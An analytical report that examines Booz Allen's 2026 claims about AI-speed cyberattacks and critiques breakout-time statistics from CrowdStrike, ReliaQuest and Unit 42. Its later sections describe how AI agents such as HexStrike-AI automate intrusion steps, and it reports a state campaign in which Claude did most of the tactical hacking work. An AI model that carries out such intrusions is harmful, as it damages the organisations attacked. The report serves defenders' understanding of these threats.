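# Booz Allen's 2026 report on AI and attacker breakout times

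## What the report says and the terms it uses

*When Cyberattacks Happen at AI Speed* is a threat report that Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor, published on 16 March 2026. It mainly argues that artificial intelligence (AI) has made intrusions into computer networks so fast that defenders working at human pace cannot stop them in time. The argument relies heavily on Booz Allen's claim that intruders in 2025 needed less than 30 minutes on average to get from the first machine they controlled to others in the same organization. Booz Allen calls the difference between how fast attackers move and how fast defenders respond the *speed gap*, and argues that AI is widening it.

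Booz Allen provides the full report through a download form. The claims also appear publicly in the company's summaries, a press release and several press accounts, which agree on the main points. On its summary page, *AI Cyberattacks Are Accelerating*, Booz Allen describes an older routine of detecting, investigating, deciding and responding, based on the assumption that some time would pass between an intrusion and its damage. "AI has erased that gap," the company writes. Read literally, this is too strong, since half an hour is still some time. Much of the dispute is about whether defenders can learn to use that time.

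### The company

Booz Allen is based in McLean, Virginia, and traces its history back more than 112 years. Its customers include all six branches of the US military, the National Security Agency and the Department of Veterans Affairs. In its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, Booz Allen reports about 31,500 employees, roughly 77% of whom hold security clearances. It warns investors that it depends on US government contracts for "substantially all" of its revenue. That revenue was $11.22 billion in the year to March 2026, according to the Associated Press' earnings summary, *Booz Allen* (2026).

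Besides its government work, Booz Allen sells AI security products and runs an incident response business, whose specialists investigate intrusions for victims, remove the intruders and restore damaged systems. It says it handles more than 1,000 incidents a year. *Digital Forensic Investigations & Incident Response* lists services including forensic work, ransomware recovery and exercises that rehearse an attack. The company therefore sees many intrusions first-hand, although its 30-minute figure closely matches the 29-minute average from the security company CrowdStrike that TechRadar reported in *This is an AI arms race*.

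### An intrusion from first access to ransom

The report's argument is about the time between particular events in an intrusion. A criminal group that wants money from a company, for example, begins with reconnaissance, scanning the company's systems from outside and collecting information about them. It then needs a way in, such as a stolen password, an employee who falls for a fake email, or a flaw in software that can be reached from the internet. A *zero-day* is a software flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is available. Older flaws work just as well if the victim has not yet installed the fix, or patch. *Initial access* is the moment an intruder first gains control of a machine or account inside an organization.

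*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a later Booz Allen paper, gives a conventional list of the stages between that moment and the theft. The intruder first establishes a foothold, a stable presence that will survive events such as a restart of the machine. They then obtain passwords and other credentials, and with them the wider rights of an administrator. A different group may carry out these stages, because some criminals specialize in breaking in and pass the access on. *Hand-off time* is the time between one group's initial access and a second group's taking over the intrusion.

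The first machine the group compromises, perhaps a receptionist's laptop, is seldom worth much. The group wants what is on other machines. *Lateral movement* is moving from the first compromised machine or account to others in the same organization, and *breakout time* is the time from initial access to the first lateral movement. Defenders care about this interval because, until the first lateral movement, they can largely end the intrusion by cutting off one machine. Afterwards, they have to find out how many machines the intruder has reached.

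Published definitions of breakout time differ slightly. In the strict sense, it ends when attackers move laterally to other machines. *Cyberattack Breakout in Just 27 Seconds?*, from IBTimes UK, defines it this way, as does a set of Booz Allen slides that shares the report's title, *When Cyberattacks Happen at AI Speed* (2026). Booz Allen's press release of 20 March (2026) instead defines it as ending with the "ability to move into other systems", which an intruder may have for a while before using it.

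The *security operations center* (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's systems and responds to alerts. Security software produces many alerts, most of them harmless, so the team first sorts them to decide which need investigation, a step called *triage*. If an alert turns out to be real, the next step is *containment*, which means stopping the intruder from spreading, for example by isolating a machine or revoking an account's access. The team then removes the intruder and repairs the damage, which is called *remediation*.

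*Dwell time* is the number of days an intruder is present before the defenders detect the intrusion. It is easy to confuse with breakout time, but an intrusion can have a very short breakout time and a long dwell time. For example, an intruder might reach a second machine in 20 minutes and then go unnoticed for two weeks. Only breakout time bears directly on how quickly the SOC would have had to act to keep the intruder to one machine.

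The criminals finish with *exfiltration* (copying data out of the victim's systems), *ransomware* (software that encrypts the victim's files until the victim pays), or both. CrowdStrike calls financially motivated intrusions like these *eCrime*, as opposed to state espionage. A spy may take the same route through the network but has no ransom to demand, and so has good reason to stay there undetected.

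Booz Allen's *AI Cyber Insights* describes a fictional but ordinary attack. A company blocks a list of suspicious internet addresses, but the block does not cover an abandoned server that nobody has recorded. The security team has alerts that might have exposed the attack, but it cannot sort them and connect the significant ones. After 48 hours the hackers return to one of the company's main groups of servers, now with access to its domain (the system that manages accounts and machines across a network), and begin stealing and encrypting data. Booz Allen's *Navigating Ransomware Attacks* describes a client case in which intruders had already encrypted the network of a Fortune 500 company and demanded a multi-million-dollar ransom. The company had Booz Allen on retainer before the attack and restored its systems without paying.

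In the fictional story, the damage comes two days in, so a breakout within 30 minutes would be an early event. A short breakout time does not necessarily mean that data is stolen within half an hour, though theft can start that quickly. TechRadar's account of the CrowdStrike figures includes a case in which exfiltration began four minutes after initial access.

### The argument

With these terms in hand, Booz Allen's reasoning is short enough to set out as a list:

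1. AI shortens attacks.
2. Average breakout time is now under 30 minutes.
3. Most defense still runs on a human timeline.
4. Defenders must therefore automate.

According to the report's summary page, a single operator can now do in minutes what once took coordinated teams days. The technology behind this is the *AI agent*, a language model that is connected to tools and can plan and carry out a series of steps by itself. CyberScoop reported in *Attackers are exploiting AI faster than defenders can keep up* that Booz Allen distinguishes two ways of using AI in an attack. In the first, a hacker makes the key decisions and uses a language model to work faster and against more targets. In the second, which Booz Allen calls orchestration, the hacker connects the model to hacking tools, points it at a target, sets limits and lets it run.

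The evidence for this step is mostly incidents. According to *Attackers Operate at Machine Speed*, by the data-security vendor Kiteworks, Booz Allen assembled a timeline of AI-enabled operations from 2023 to early 2026. It includes HexStrike, an open-source AI tool that attackers reportedly used to exploit more than 8,000 systems in under ten minutes, and a Chinese state-sponsored campaign in which Anthropic's Claude handled 80–90% of the tactical work. These cases are good evidence that AI can speed up an attack, but we can infer little from them about how many of the intrusions behind the 2025 average involved AI.

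Booz Allen's figures measure different periods. According to the press release, the time needed to get through an organization's outer defenses has fallen from weeks or months to "as little as a few minutes". That work happens before initial access, so it isn't part of breakout time, and neither is the HexStrike figure. The claim about days turning into minutes covers a whole multi-step operation. Only the 30-minute figure is an average. The others describe what attackers can now do, or did once.

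Booz Allen describes the pace of defense as "triage in hours, remediation in days, patching in weeks", which the trade outlet Industrial Cyber quoted in *Booz Allen warns AI‑driven cyberattacks outpace human-driven defenses across critical infrastructure* (2026). Of these three delays, triage conflicts most directly with breakout time. Patching is meant to close a flaw before anyone uses it, so its deadline is initial access. Remediation can take days without disaster if containment has already worked. But suppose an alert goes off at initial access, the intruder breaks out 30 minutes later, and an analyst first looks at the alert two hours after it went off. By then the intruder has had an hour and a half among the other machines.

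Triage is also slow because intruders increasingly log in with real accounts. The SOC then has no malicious file to find and must notice that a trusted account is behaving oddly. Brad Medairy, who leads Booz Allen's national cyber business, made this point in remarks that the trade site ExecutiveBiz quoted.

Booz Allen concludes from this that waiting for a person to approve each response takes too long. According to ExecutiveBiz, the company asks organizations to let software carry out preapproved containment, protect AI platforms as critical infrastructure, and divide security work between people and AI. The case for automatic containment is stronger than the rest of the argument might suggest, because it could hold even if AI had little to do with the fall in breakout time. If the average intruder breaks out in under 30 minutes, a SOC that needs two hours is too slow whether the intruder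 used a language model, a better script or a stolen password. But the timing alone does not show that the automation must itself use AI, since a fixed rule that isolates a machine under stated conditions also works in seconds.

According to Industrial Cyber, Booz Allen also says that in 2026 AI-enabled threats "are outpacing" cyber defenses, with unprecedented risks to national security and economic stability. ExecutiveBiz also uses the present tense, so the claim is a description of what Booz Allen believed was already happening in mid-March, not a forecast. Booz Allen based it on an average from 2025 and a set of incidents that ended in early 2026. Events later in the year can show whether the description remained true, but not whether it was true when Booz Allen published it.

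### The Vellox launch and outside opinion

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the report's conclusions. On 20 March, four days after the report came out, it announced a suite of AI security products called Vellox, which it planned to show at the RSAC security conference the following week. In the announcement, the company cited the under-30-minutes figure and went straight on to the need for defense by AI agents. Of the five products, one was generally available, two were in limited preview and two were "launching soon". Vellox Responder, which is meant to contain and repair intrusions automatically and so comes closest to the report's main recommendation, was one of the two launching soon. A second product, Vellox Ranger, which writes threat detections for a customer's systems, became generally available in July, when Booz Allen (2026) announced an expansion of the suite.

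Booz Allen still promotes the report and the products together on its *Cybersecurity* page, and it tells investors in the Form 10-K that it builds technology to close the "speed gap". Help Net Security's *Booz Allen’s Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure* reproduced most of the launch announcement nearly word for word, including the 30-minute figure, so the article and the press release are not independent sources for that number.

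CyberScoop noted that Booz Allen has AI products of its own, but judged that the report's main conclusions agree with those of independent experts. It was referring to the fairly narrow point that large language models have greatly helped criminals and state hackers. Later work from more impartial sources supports that point. The US Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programs for Congress, found in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) that AI is increasing the speed and scale of malicious activity, and listed the use of agents to carry out several stages of an attack as an emerging trend. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026), a survey of research from around the Black Hat security conference in August, reports that AI is adding speed and scale while the methods of attack stay familiar.

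People who agree that AI helps attackers don't all agree on the remedy. The security blog MalwareTech, in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), dismisses much of the talk of machine speed as marketing and points out that very fast attacks have existed for decades. The Morris worm, a self-spreading program that a Cornell student released in 1988, infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003, the number of machines infected with another worm, SQL Slammer, doubled every 8.5 seconds. The comparison is imperfect, because a worm repeats what its author built into it, while an AI agent can try something else when a step fails. But MalwareTech mainly argues that the measures that stop even the fastest attacks are not particularly novel and that none of them requires AI. If that is right, Booz Allen could be correct about the speed of attacks but wrong that defenders need AI to respond to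 them.

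## How breakout time is measured and where the 30-minute figure comes from

Booz Allen claims in its press release that average breakout time in 2025 "dropped to under 30 minutes, with the fastest cases measured in seconds". It repeats the figure in its slides but names no source in either place. It also gives no average for any earlier year, although "dropped" implies a comparison with one.

Both halves of the claim match figures that CrowdStrike published 20 days before Booz Allen's report came out. On 24 February 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that average eCrime breakout time had fallen to 29 minutes in 2025 and that the fastest breakout it had ever observed took 27 seconds. On the same day, ReliaQuest (2026), which runs security operations for more than 1,000 customers, reported a 2025 average of 34 minutes and a fastest case of 4 minutes, neither of which fits Booz Allen's description.

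CrowdStrike is the most likely source of the 30-minute figure, though this is inferred from matching numbers and hasn't been confirmed. Booz Allen could have calculated its own average from its incident response work, but a company that did so would normally say how many intrusions it had timed, and Booz Allen's public material doesn't.

Some readers have treated Booz Allen's and CrowdStrike's figures as separate evidence. Kiteworks, for example, presented CrowdStrike's 29 minutes as corroboration of Booz Allen's account. If Booz Allen took its figure from CrowdStrike, both come from the same measurement and one can't corroborate the other.

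In that case Booz Allen also dropped a qualification. CrowdStrike's average covers only eCrime, and CyberScoop (2026) described it as a figure for financially motivated attackers, but Booz Allen writes about average breakout time in general. The omission is significant because Booz Allen works mainly for the US government. The intruders its customers fear presumably include many foreign spies, whom CrowdStrike's 29-minute average excludes.

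ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Warns AI-Enabled Cyberthreats Outpacing Defenses in New Report* (2026) says in one sentence that AI has cut the time attackers need from days to minutes and that average breakout time fell below 30 minutes. Readers could easily conclude, wrongly, that the average breakout used to take days. The longest of the CrowdStrike averages given below, which go back to 2017, is under ten hours.

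### What CrowdStrike times

In February 2018 Dmitri Alperovitch, CrowdStrike's co-founder and then its chief technology officer, told eWEEK (2018) that breakout time is how long an attacker takes to move beyond the first machine they compromise. The average for 2017 was 1 hour and 58 minutes. Attackers spent that time looking around, working out where to go next and how to gain wider privileges.

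Alperovitch presented this as fairly good news because two hours, though short, gave defenders a chance to contain an intrusion before it became a breach. Alperovitch thought the best organizations should detect an intruder within one minute, investigate within about ten, and eject the intruder and clean up within an hour. Even done one after another, those steps take 71 minutes, which left 47 minutes to spare in 2017. With an average breakout time of 29 minutes, a team that met the first two targets would have 18 minutes left for the hour-long third step. That overstates the problem somewhat, since only containment has to happen before the breakout and the rest of the cleanup can wait.

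CrowdStrike has since changed the wording of the definition. In its report on 2018, CrowdStrike (2019) defined breakout time as the time from when an intruder compromises the first machine to when the intruder "can move laterally" to other systems. CrowdStrike (2026) describes it as the time from initial access to lateral movement onto another system. The 2019 wording, which is close to the one in Booz Allen's press release, would produce shorter times if read literally. CrowdStrike's public summaries don't show whether the measurement changed along with the wording.

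The start of the clock has probably become the harder part to pin down. The typical intrusion began on a machine in 2017, but now it often begins with an account. CrowdStrike reports that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, and that intruders moved through valid accounts, cloud services and online business software. Suppose a criminal signs in to an employee's email with a stolen password and a minute later uses the same password to open the company's online file store. If the file store counts as another system, the breakout took one minute and needed only a second login. Otherwise, the criminal has not yet broken out. Two analysts could reasonably disagree about this, so the recorded time would depend on the analyst.

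Investigators also have to work out when the intruder arrived, which can be difficult if the point of entry kept poor records. Many intruders enter through firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network, and CrowdStrike says these devices typically lack comprehensive monitoring. If an intruder takes over a firewall at 9:00, reaches a monitored server at 9:40 and reaches a second server at 9:45, the true breakout time is 40 minutes. An investigator who cannot reconstruct what happened on the firewall will first see the intruder at 9:40 and may record 5 minutes.

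The starting point is also unclear when one criminal sells access to another, because the clock could start with the seller's first login or the buyer's. Google's security firm Mandiant measures this hand-off time separately.

In its public summaries, CrowdStrike doesn't explain how it handles any of these cases or give the number of intrusions behind the 29-minute figure. It also leaves out the median breakout time and any measure of how widely the times varied. It says it tracks more than 280 named adversaries, but these are groups, and one group may be responsible for a single intrusion or for hundreds.

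### Who is missing from the average

Breakout time can be measured only when an intruder breaks out, so the average excludes intrusions in which the SOC cut off the first machine in time. Because slow intruders give the SOC longer to do this, the intrusions that remain in the data will tend to be the fast ones.

This can make a large difference. If five intruders would need 10, 20, 30, 90 and 150 minutes to break out with no interference, their average is 60 minutes. If the SOC always isolates the first machine after an hour, only the three fastest intruders break out, and the recorded average is 20 minutes. Better defence has lowered the average even though no attacker has become faster.

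Statisticians call this problem censoring. It also arises in medical trials, where patients who are still alive when the trial ends have no survival time to record. The standard solution is to keep such cases and count them as lasting at least as long as they were observed. In the example, the two intruders whom the SOC stopped would count as needing more than an hour. CrowdStrike does not say publicly whether it makes any such correction.

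It is unclear how many intrusions CrowdStrike timed to produce the average in its 2018 figures. The company said the figures drew on more than 30,000 breach attempts it had stopped that year, while Alperovitch, in the same announcement, referred to more than 30,000 intrusions its teams had investigated. A stopped breach can still include a breakout, since defenders may catch an intruder who has reached other machines but not yet taken any data. But they presumably caught some intruders on the first machine, and those cases had no breakout time. CrowdStrike therefore probably timed fewer than 30,000 intrusions, perhaps far fewer.

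The average breakout time leaves out slow intruders whom defenders caught, and it also leaves out some very fast thefts. In August 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) described an intrusion in which a criminal group it calls SNARKY SPIDER went from taking over an account to stealing data in less than five minutes. The group specializes in online business applications that employees reach through a single company login. If everything a thief wants is in the first application, the thief never needs to move laterally, so the theft doesn't affect the average.

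CrowdStrike's figures cover only organizations that run its software, use its threat-hunting team, or call in its incident responders. It is unclear whether leaving out other organizations raises or lowers the average breakout time. Companies that pay for professional monitoring probably have better internal barriers, which should slow intruders down. But intruders who expect to be noticed also have more reason to hurry than those in an unmonitored network. CrowdStrike's customers change from year to year, which may account for part of any change in the average.

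### The yearly figures

CrowdStrike has not published a continuous series of breakout times under a single definition. The 2017 figure, as eWEEK reported it, covers attackers in general. In its announcement for 2018, CrowdStrike ranked five kinds of attacker separately. More recent averages are for eCrime. The 48-minute figure for 2024 comes from a trade-press account, *CrowdStrike 2025 Global Threat Report* (Yadav, 2025). The 62-minute figure for 2023 is the least certain because it comes from a blog, AI Shield Daily (2026), which credits CrowdStrike but calls the numbers medians, while CrowdStrike calls its 2025 figure an average. This section has no figures for 2019 to 2022.

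| Year | Average breakout time | Attackers covered | Definition and direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 h 58 min | No restriction given | Time to escape the first machine | eWEEK |
| 2018 | 9 h 42 min | eCrime | Ends when the intruder *can* move; higher than the 2017 figure, but not like for like | CrowdStrike |
| 2018 | 5 h 9 min | Iranian state | As above | CrowdStrike |
| 2018 | 4 h 0 min | Chinese state | As above | CrowdStrike |
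| 2018 | 2 h 20 min | North Korean state | As above | CrowdStrike |
| 2018 | 19 min | Russian state | As above | CrowdStrike |
| 2019–2022 | – | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 62 min | Not specified | Not specified | AI Shield Daily |
| 2024 | 48 min | eCrime | Fell | Yadav |
| 2025 | 29 min | eCrime | Initial access to movement onto another system; fell | CrowdStrike |

The 48-minute figure for 2024 is consistent with the 65% increase in speed that CrowdStrike reports for 2025. Dividing 48 by the 2025 figure of 29 minutes gives 1.66, which matches to within rounding. CrowdStrike makes that comparison for eCrime, so the 2024 figure must also be for eCrime.

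The average breakout time very probably rose between 2017 and 2018, so attackers have not become steadily faster. The 2018 eCrime figure is almost five times the 2017 average of 1 hour 58 minutes, but the two aren't directly comparable because criminals were the slowest of the five kinds of attacker. The combined 2018 average would be lowest if the Russian groups, by far the fastest, had carried out every intrusion that was not eCrime. Even then, it would exceed the 2017 average if eCrime made up more than about 18% of intrusions, and its share was almost certainly higher.

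In 2018, intruders working for Russia already averaged 18 minutes and 49 seconds, below the threshold that Booz Allen presents as a sign of AI speed. They were about 31 times as fast as the average criminal, who took 9 hours and 42 minutes. The criminal average has since fallen to 29 minutes, a twentieth of the 2018 figure. If the 62 minutes for 2023 also refers to eCrime, the average had already fallen more than ninefold by that year and has a little more than halved since.

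CrowdStrike's public summaries of the 2025 data give no average for state groups, so it is unclear how fast they are now. If breakout times still vary as much between groups as they did in 2018, the eCrime average is a poor guide to any of them. Booz Allen's unqualified average is therefore weakest for state groups, where a military or intelligence customer would want to use it.

CrowdStrike did not update the average breakout time in its August 2026 announcement, so 29 minutes is still the latest figure. The fastest breakout it has recorded also fell, from 51 seconds in 2024 (CrowdStrike, 2025) to 27 seconds in 2025. These records are weak evidence about attackers in general, because the more intrusions a company observes, the more likely it is to see an exceptionally fast one. The 27-second case shows that a breakout can happen before anyone could plausibly read an alert, but not how often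 that happens.

### What the percentages and the average mean

The average breakout time fell from 48 minutes to 29, a reduction of 40%. Speed, measured as breakouts per hour, rose by about 65%, from 1.25 to 2.07. Kiteworks confused the two when it wrote that breakout time was "down 65% year-over-year". A fall of that size would have brought the average to about 17 minutes.

ReliaQuest calculates its percentages the other way. It says average breakout was 29% quicker in 2025, meaning that the time fell by 29%, from 48 minutes to 34. The 65% and 29% in the two press releases can make CrowdStrike's change look more than twice as large as ReliaQuest's, but the results are much closer when calculated on the same basis. Breakout time fell by 40% in CrowdStrike's figures and 29% in ReliaQuest's, which is equivalent to increases in speed of 65% and 41%.

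The average itself is harder to interpret. If five breakouts took 1, 4, 10, 20 and 110 minutes, the mean would be 29 minutes, the same as CrowdStrike's figure for 2025, but the median would be only 10. A SOC that contained every intruder after 28 minutes would be faster than the average breakout, but four of the five intruders would already have broken out.

Real breakout times probably have this lopsided shape. A breakout can be at most 29 minutes faster than a 29-minute average, but it can easily be several hours slower, and a few slow cases raise the mean a lot. If so, the typical breakout takes less than 29 minutes, and the warning to defenders should be stronger than Booz Allen's. In *Speed Wins When Identity Fails*, Feminella and Keyes (2026) similarly warn, about ReliaQuest's own figures, that averages can hide the fastest intrusions, which are the real danger.

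But the same lopsidedness weakens the claim that attackers in general have sped up. If the slowest of the five breakouts had taken 205 minutes instead of 110, the mean would be 48 minutes, CrowdStrike's figure for 2024, and the median would still be 10. The mean can therefore fall from 48 to 29 minutes because one slow intruder got faster, with no change in the other four. In a large sample no single case would have such an effect, but a drop in the proportion of slow cases would. That could happen because slow groups learned to work faster, because they stopped operating, or because defenders began to catch more of them on the first machine, and only some of these changes would be bad news.

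A published median would therefore be useful. If it had also fallen by about 40%, it would be hard to argue that only the slower breakouts had changed. The share of intruders who broke out within 5, 15, 30 and 60 minutes, counting those whom defenders stopped, would be even more useful. A security manager could look up the team's own response time in such a table and see how many intruders would break out before the team responded, which the mean does not show.

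### ReliaQuest's average

By summer 2026 Booz Allen was using figures from a different company, ReliaQuest. *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* (Medairy and Turner, 2026), an article in Booz Allen's magazine by two of its executives, cites an average of 34 minutes and a fastest case of 4 minutes. It does not mention the earlier figure of less than 30 minutes. The change is not improper, and naming the source is an improvement on the press release, but Booz Allen gave two averages for the same year within a few months, one below 30 minutes and one above.

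ReliaQuest (2026) defines breakout time as the interval between initial compromise and lateral movement, which is practically the same as CrowdStrike's definition. But ReliaQuest draws on its own customers' incidents and, unlike CrowdStrike, does not restrict the average to eCrime. Feminella and Keyes write that the 2025 report rests on thousands of incidents, but they do not say how many of these had a breakout time that investigators could establish. Bromley, Evans and Keyes (2025) write in *From Data to Defense* that the previous year's report used true-positive incidents, meaning alerts that turned out to be genuine attacks. This sensibly excludes false alarms, which have no breakout, but it does not solve the problem of intruders whom the SOC stopped before they moved laterally.

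For 2024, ReliaQuest and CrowdStrike both reported an average of 48 minutes. The exact match is something of a coincidence, since the companies have different customers and analysts, though they might well get similar results from timing much the same criminals. Their 2025 averages were five minutes apart, at 29 and 34 minutes. A handful of slow cases could account for that whole difference. In the five-case example, changing the slowest breakout from 110 minutes to 135 raises the mean from 29 to 34. Without the sample sizes and the spread, nobody outside the two companies can tell whether the gap is meaningful.

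Their fastest cases look much further apart, at 27 seconds and 4 minutes. This is less of a contradiction than it appears, because each is a single event, and CrowdStrike may simply have seen more intrusions. ReliaQuest's own record went from 27 minutes in 2024 to 4 minutes in 2025, a far greater change than the one in its average. (The recurrence of 27, in minutes for one company and seconds for the other, is an accident that has surely misled somebody.)

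Breakout times don't include work that attackers do before they enter a network. Feminella and Keyes report that in 47% of ReliaQuest's incidents, the attackers had obtained high privileges before entering, for instance by deceiving a help desk into resetting an administrator's password. Alperovitch had described gaining privileges as part of what filled the two hours in 2017, but these attackers do that work before they log in. Suppose one attacker spends an hour inside a network acquiring an administrator's rights and then breaks out, while another spends two hours on the telephone acquiring the same rights and breaks out five minutes after logging in. The second attack takes longer overall but has a much shorter breakout time.

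Defenders can only respond to what happens inside the network, so a shorter breakout time gives them less time to act, whatever the reason for it. But a shorter breakout time does not necessarily mean that attackers are completing the same tasks more quickly.

The averages also depend on which campaigns hit a security company's customers. ReliaQuest says that one malicious program, BoaLoader, was a factor in nearly 20% of the incidents it observed in 2025, although the program appeared only in the later part of the year. BoaLoader poses as useful software, such as a PDF editor, and can sit on a network for months. ReliaQuest does not explain whether its breakout average includes BoaLoader's victims, or what times it recorded for them. When one program can be involved in so many incidents, a change of several minutes in the average from one year to the next is not surprising.

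### Unit 42's time to exfiltration

Medairy and Turner also cite Palo Alto Networks, another large security company, for a fall from 4.8 hours to 1.2 hours. Unit 42, the company's incident response and research division, measures a different interval, from initial compromise to confirmed data theft. Data theft usually comes after lateral movement, though an intruder who finds valuable data on the first machine can skip the breakout.

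Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* discloses more about its method than the public summaries from CrowdStrike or ReliaQuest. Its data come from more than 750 cases that Unit 42 handled between 1 October 2024 and 30 September 2025. The clients ranged from organizations with fewer than 50 staff to some with more than 100,000, and had headquarters in over 50 countries, with about 65% in the United States. Unit 42 says every case had become serious enough for the client's SOC to ask for help. The data therefore exclude intrusions that in-house teams handled alone and, presumably, most of those that software blocked automatically.

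Unit 42 also acknowledges that its cases may be unrepresentative in some ways. More and more of its clients are large organizations with mature security. It emphasized cases that reveal new trends, which for some topics meant using a smaller part of the data. Many clients needed help with the same two software flaws, so it corrected for the excessive weight of those cases in the sample. Unit 42 presents its speed figures as a comparison of calendar 2024 with calendar 2025, but it stopped collecting cases for the report at the end of September, so the 2025 figure may cover only nine months.

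The 1.2 hours, or 72 minutes, applies to the fastest quarter of intrusions. In 2024 the equivalent was 285 minutes. Across all cases, the median time to exfiltration was two days, 40 times as long, which is good evidence that intrusion times are lopsided. Unit 42 gives no 2024 median for comparison, so its figures show that the fastest attackers sped up but not whether the typical attacker did. *AI, Automation and Attacks* (2026), a later article on Unit 42's website, goes further and describes attacks that once took days as now taking hours. But at least half of the cases in the report still took two days or more.

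Even among the fastest attackers, the fourfold fall is less dramatic than it sounds. Unit 42 also reports the share of incidents that reached exfiltration in under an hour, and that share rose only from 19% to 22%. The two results fit together as follows, if they describe the same cases and 72 minutes marks the boundary of the fastest quarter:

1. In 2024, 19% of cases took less than an hour, and it took 285 minutes to reach 25%.
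2. The share of 2024 cases that took 72 minutes or less was therefore somewhere between 19% and 25%.
3. In 2025, the share that took 72 minutes or less was 25%.

The share of cases under 72 minutes rose by at most six percentage points from the year before. That cut the headline figure by three-quarters because very few of the 2024 cases lay between one hour and nearly five. When there are so few cases around the 25% mark, a small change in the number of fast cases moves the mark a long way. The acceleration may well be real, but "four times faster" describes only how far that mark moved, and most intrusions were far from it.

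Even the size of the speedup has changed in retelling. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), the announcement of the study, has "Attacks Now 4x Faster" in its title, which correctly reflects the drop from 285 to 72 minutes. The web summary of Medairy and Turner's article gives "3x faster than in 2025". The baseline should be 2024, since the faster figure is from 2025, and the multiple should be four, based on the 4.8 and 1.2 hours in the full article.

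### Comparing the three companies

| Company | Interval | Cases | Statistic | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Initial access to lateral movement | eCrime intrusions; number not in the public summaries | Average | 48 min | 29 min |
| ReliaQuest | Initial compromise to lateral movement | Customer incidents, from a total in the thousands | Average | 48 min | 34 min |
| Unit 42 | Initial compromise to confirmed data theft | Incident response cases, from a total of more than 750 | Fastest quarter | 285 min | 72 min |
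| Unit 42 | Initial compromise to confirmed data theft | As above | Share under one hour | 19% | 22% |
| Unit 42 | Initial compromise to confirmed data theft | As above | Median | – | 2 days |

The safest comparison is between one company's figures for two consecutive years, because its definition and type of customer have probably changed least. Compared this way, all three companies' figures show that the interval each one measures got shorter between 2024 and 2025. Their agreement carries some weight because they have different customers and Unit 42 times a different event from the other two. But they share a bias, since each sells products or services for responding to fast attacks and has no commercial reason to report that attackers have slowed down.

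CrowdStrike and ReliaQuest define breakout time similarly enough that their averages support a rough estimate of half an hour for the mean breakout in 2025, but not a precise figure. The difference between just under and just over 30 minutes matters little in practice to a SOC that takes hours to look at an alert, so Booz Allen's choice of the lower number is not very important.

Combining the breakout figures with Unit 42's is riskier. Medairy and Turner display them in a sequence: an AI-supported system finds 13 ways to attack in 26 seconds, lateral movement takes 34 minutes, exfiltration takes 1.2 hours, and the victim installs its patches in 10 to 14 days. The 34 minutes is an average across ReliaQuest's customers, while the 1.2 hours comes from the fastest quarter of Unit 42's cases. The sequence therefore doesn't describe a single attack in which the intruder breaks out after 34 minutes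 and steals the data 38 minutes later. In the typical Unit 42 case, the theft came two days after the break-in.

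## How AI speeds up the steps of an intrusion

A breakout time measures how long an intruder took to reach a second machine, but not how the intruder spent that time. Most of the work Alperovitch described, such as looking around and choosing where to go next, is a loop in which the intruder runs a program, waits for it to finish, reads the output and decides what to try next, sometimes stopping to look something up or write a script. AI can shorten some parts of this loop much more than others, and which parts depends on how the intruder uses it.

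### Amplification and orchestration

In Booz Allen's amplification model, a person still works through the loop, with help from a language model. An intruder who finds an unfamiliar backup system can ask the model how that system works instead of spending an hour reading the manual. The model can also write a script in a minute or two, or find the ten relevant lines in a thousand lines of scan results. The intruder still has to read the answer, decide whether to believe it and choose what to do next.

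In orchestration, the operator lets an AI agent read the output, pick the next step and take it, which eliminates most of the operator's thinking time. CyberScoop compares this to vibe coding, in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and lets a model write it. Scans still take as long to run, and the victim's server still takes as long to reply. The operator may also have set limits that make the agent stop and ask.

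HexStrike-AI, the open-source tool in Booz Allen's timeline of incidents, has a server that connects a language model to more than 150 security programs, such as network scanners. The security company Check Point (2025) drew attention to the tool in September 2025 and reviewed its source code. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. The model can run a scanner by naming it and supplying a few settings, and the software retries steps that fail. Check Point refers to 150 "specialized AI agents" in one place and 150 tools in another. Its description suggests that most of the 150 are conventional programs and that the intelligence comes from the model that chooses among them.

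The two models differ in how many decisions the operator keeps, and the boundary between them is blurry. Even under amplification, according to Booz Allen, one operator can "run reconnaissance, exploitation and follow-on actions across dozens of targets at once". Nobody can make every decision in that many simultaneous intrusions, so the software must be making most of them.

The table shows which delays each model should remove, judging from these descriptions and from the cases discussed later in this section.

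| Delay | Amplification | Orchestration |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up an unfamiliar system | Mostly gone | Mostly gone |
| Writing a script | Mostly gone | Mostly gone |
| Reading a program's output | Shorter | Nearly gone |
| Choosing the next step | Remains, though the model can suggest one | Nearly gone, unless the operator reserves the choice |
| Waiting for scans and replies | Remains | Remains |
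| Checking whether the AI's results are true | Remains | Remains, often after many more steps |

Suppose an intruder needs eight rounds of the loop to reach a second machine, and each round takes one minute to run a program and five minutes to think. The breakout takes 48 minutes. With amplification, a language model might cut the thinking to two minutes per round, and the breakout to 24 minutes. With orchestration, an agent that needs only ten seconds per round to choose the next step would finish in a little over nine minutes. But if the agent has to stop once for approval and the operator is away for half an hour, the breakout takes 39 minutes, which is longer than with amplification. Orchestration therefore gives the shortest breakout times only if the operator lets the agent move laterally without approval or is ready to respond right away.

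### Entry, movement and scale

In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) list speed, scale, scope and sophistication as four dimensions in which AI agents might excel. They argue that an agent needs only one of them to be useful. Booz Allen publicly groups several of these together as acceleration. To explain breakout time, we have to separate speed from scale, and also separate the speed of getting into a network from the speed of moving inside it, because the first can increase without the second.

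Much of Booz Allen's material is about faster entry. Medairy told CyberScoop that one of the biggest advantages of language models is finding where the windows are "slightly open" and quickly exploiting the weakness to gain a lasting foothold. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity*, a later Booz Allen page, mentions working exploit code in as little as five minutes. A video on the Booz Allen summary page also includes the line "Five minutes. Persistent access." Of these steps, only the foothold comes after initial access, and it comes before any lateral movement.

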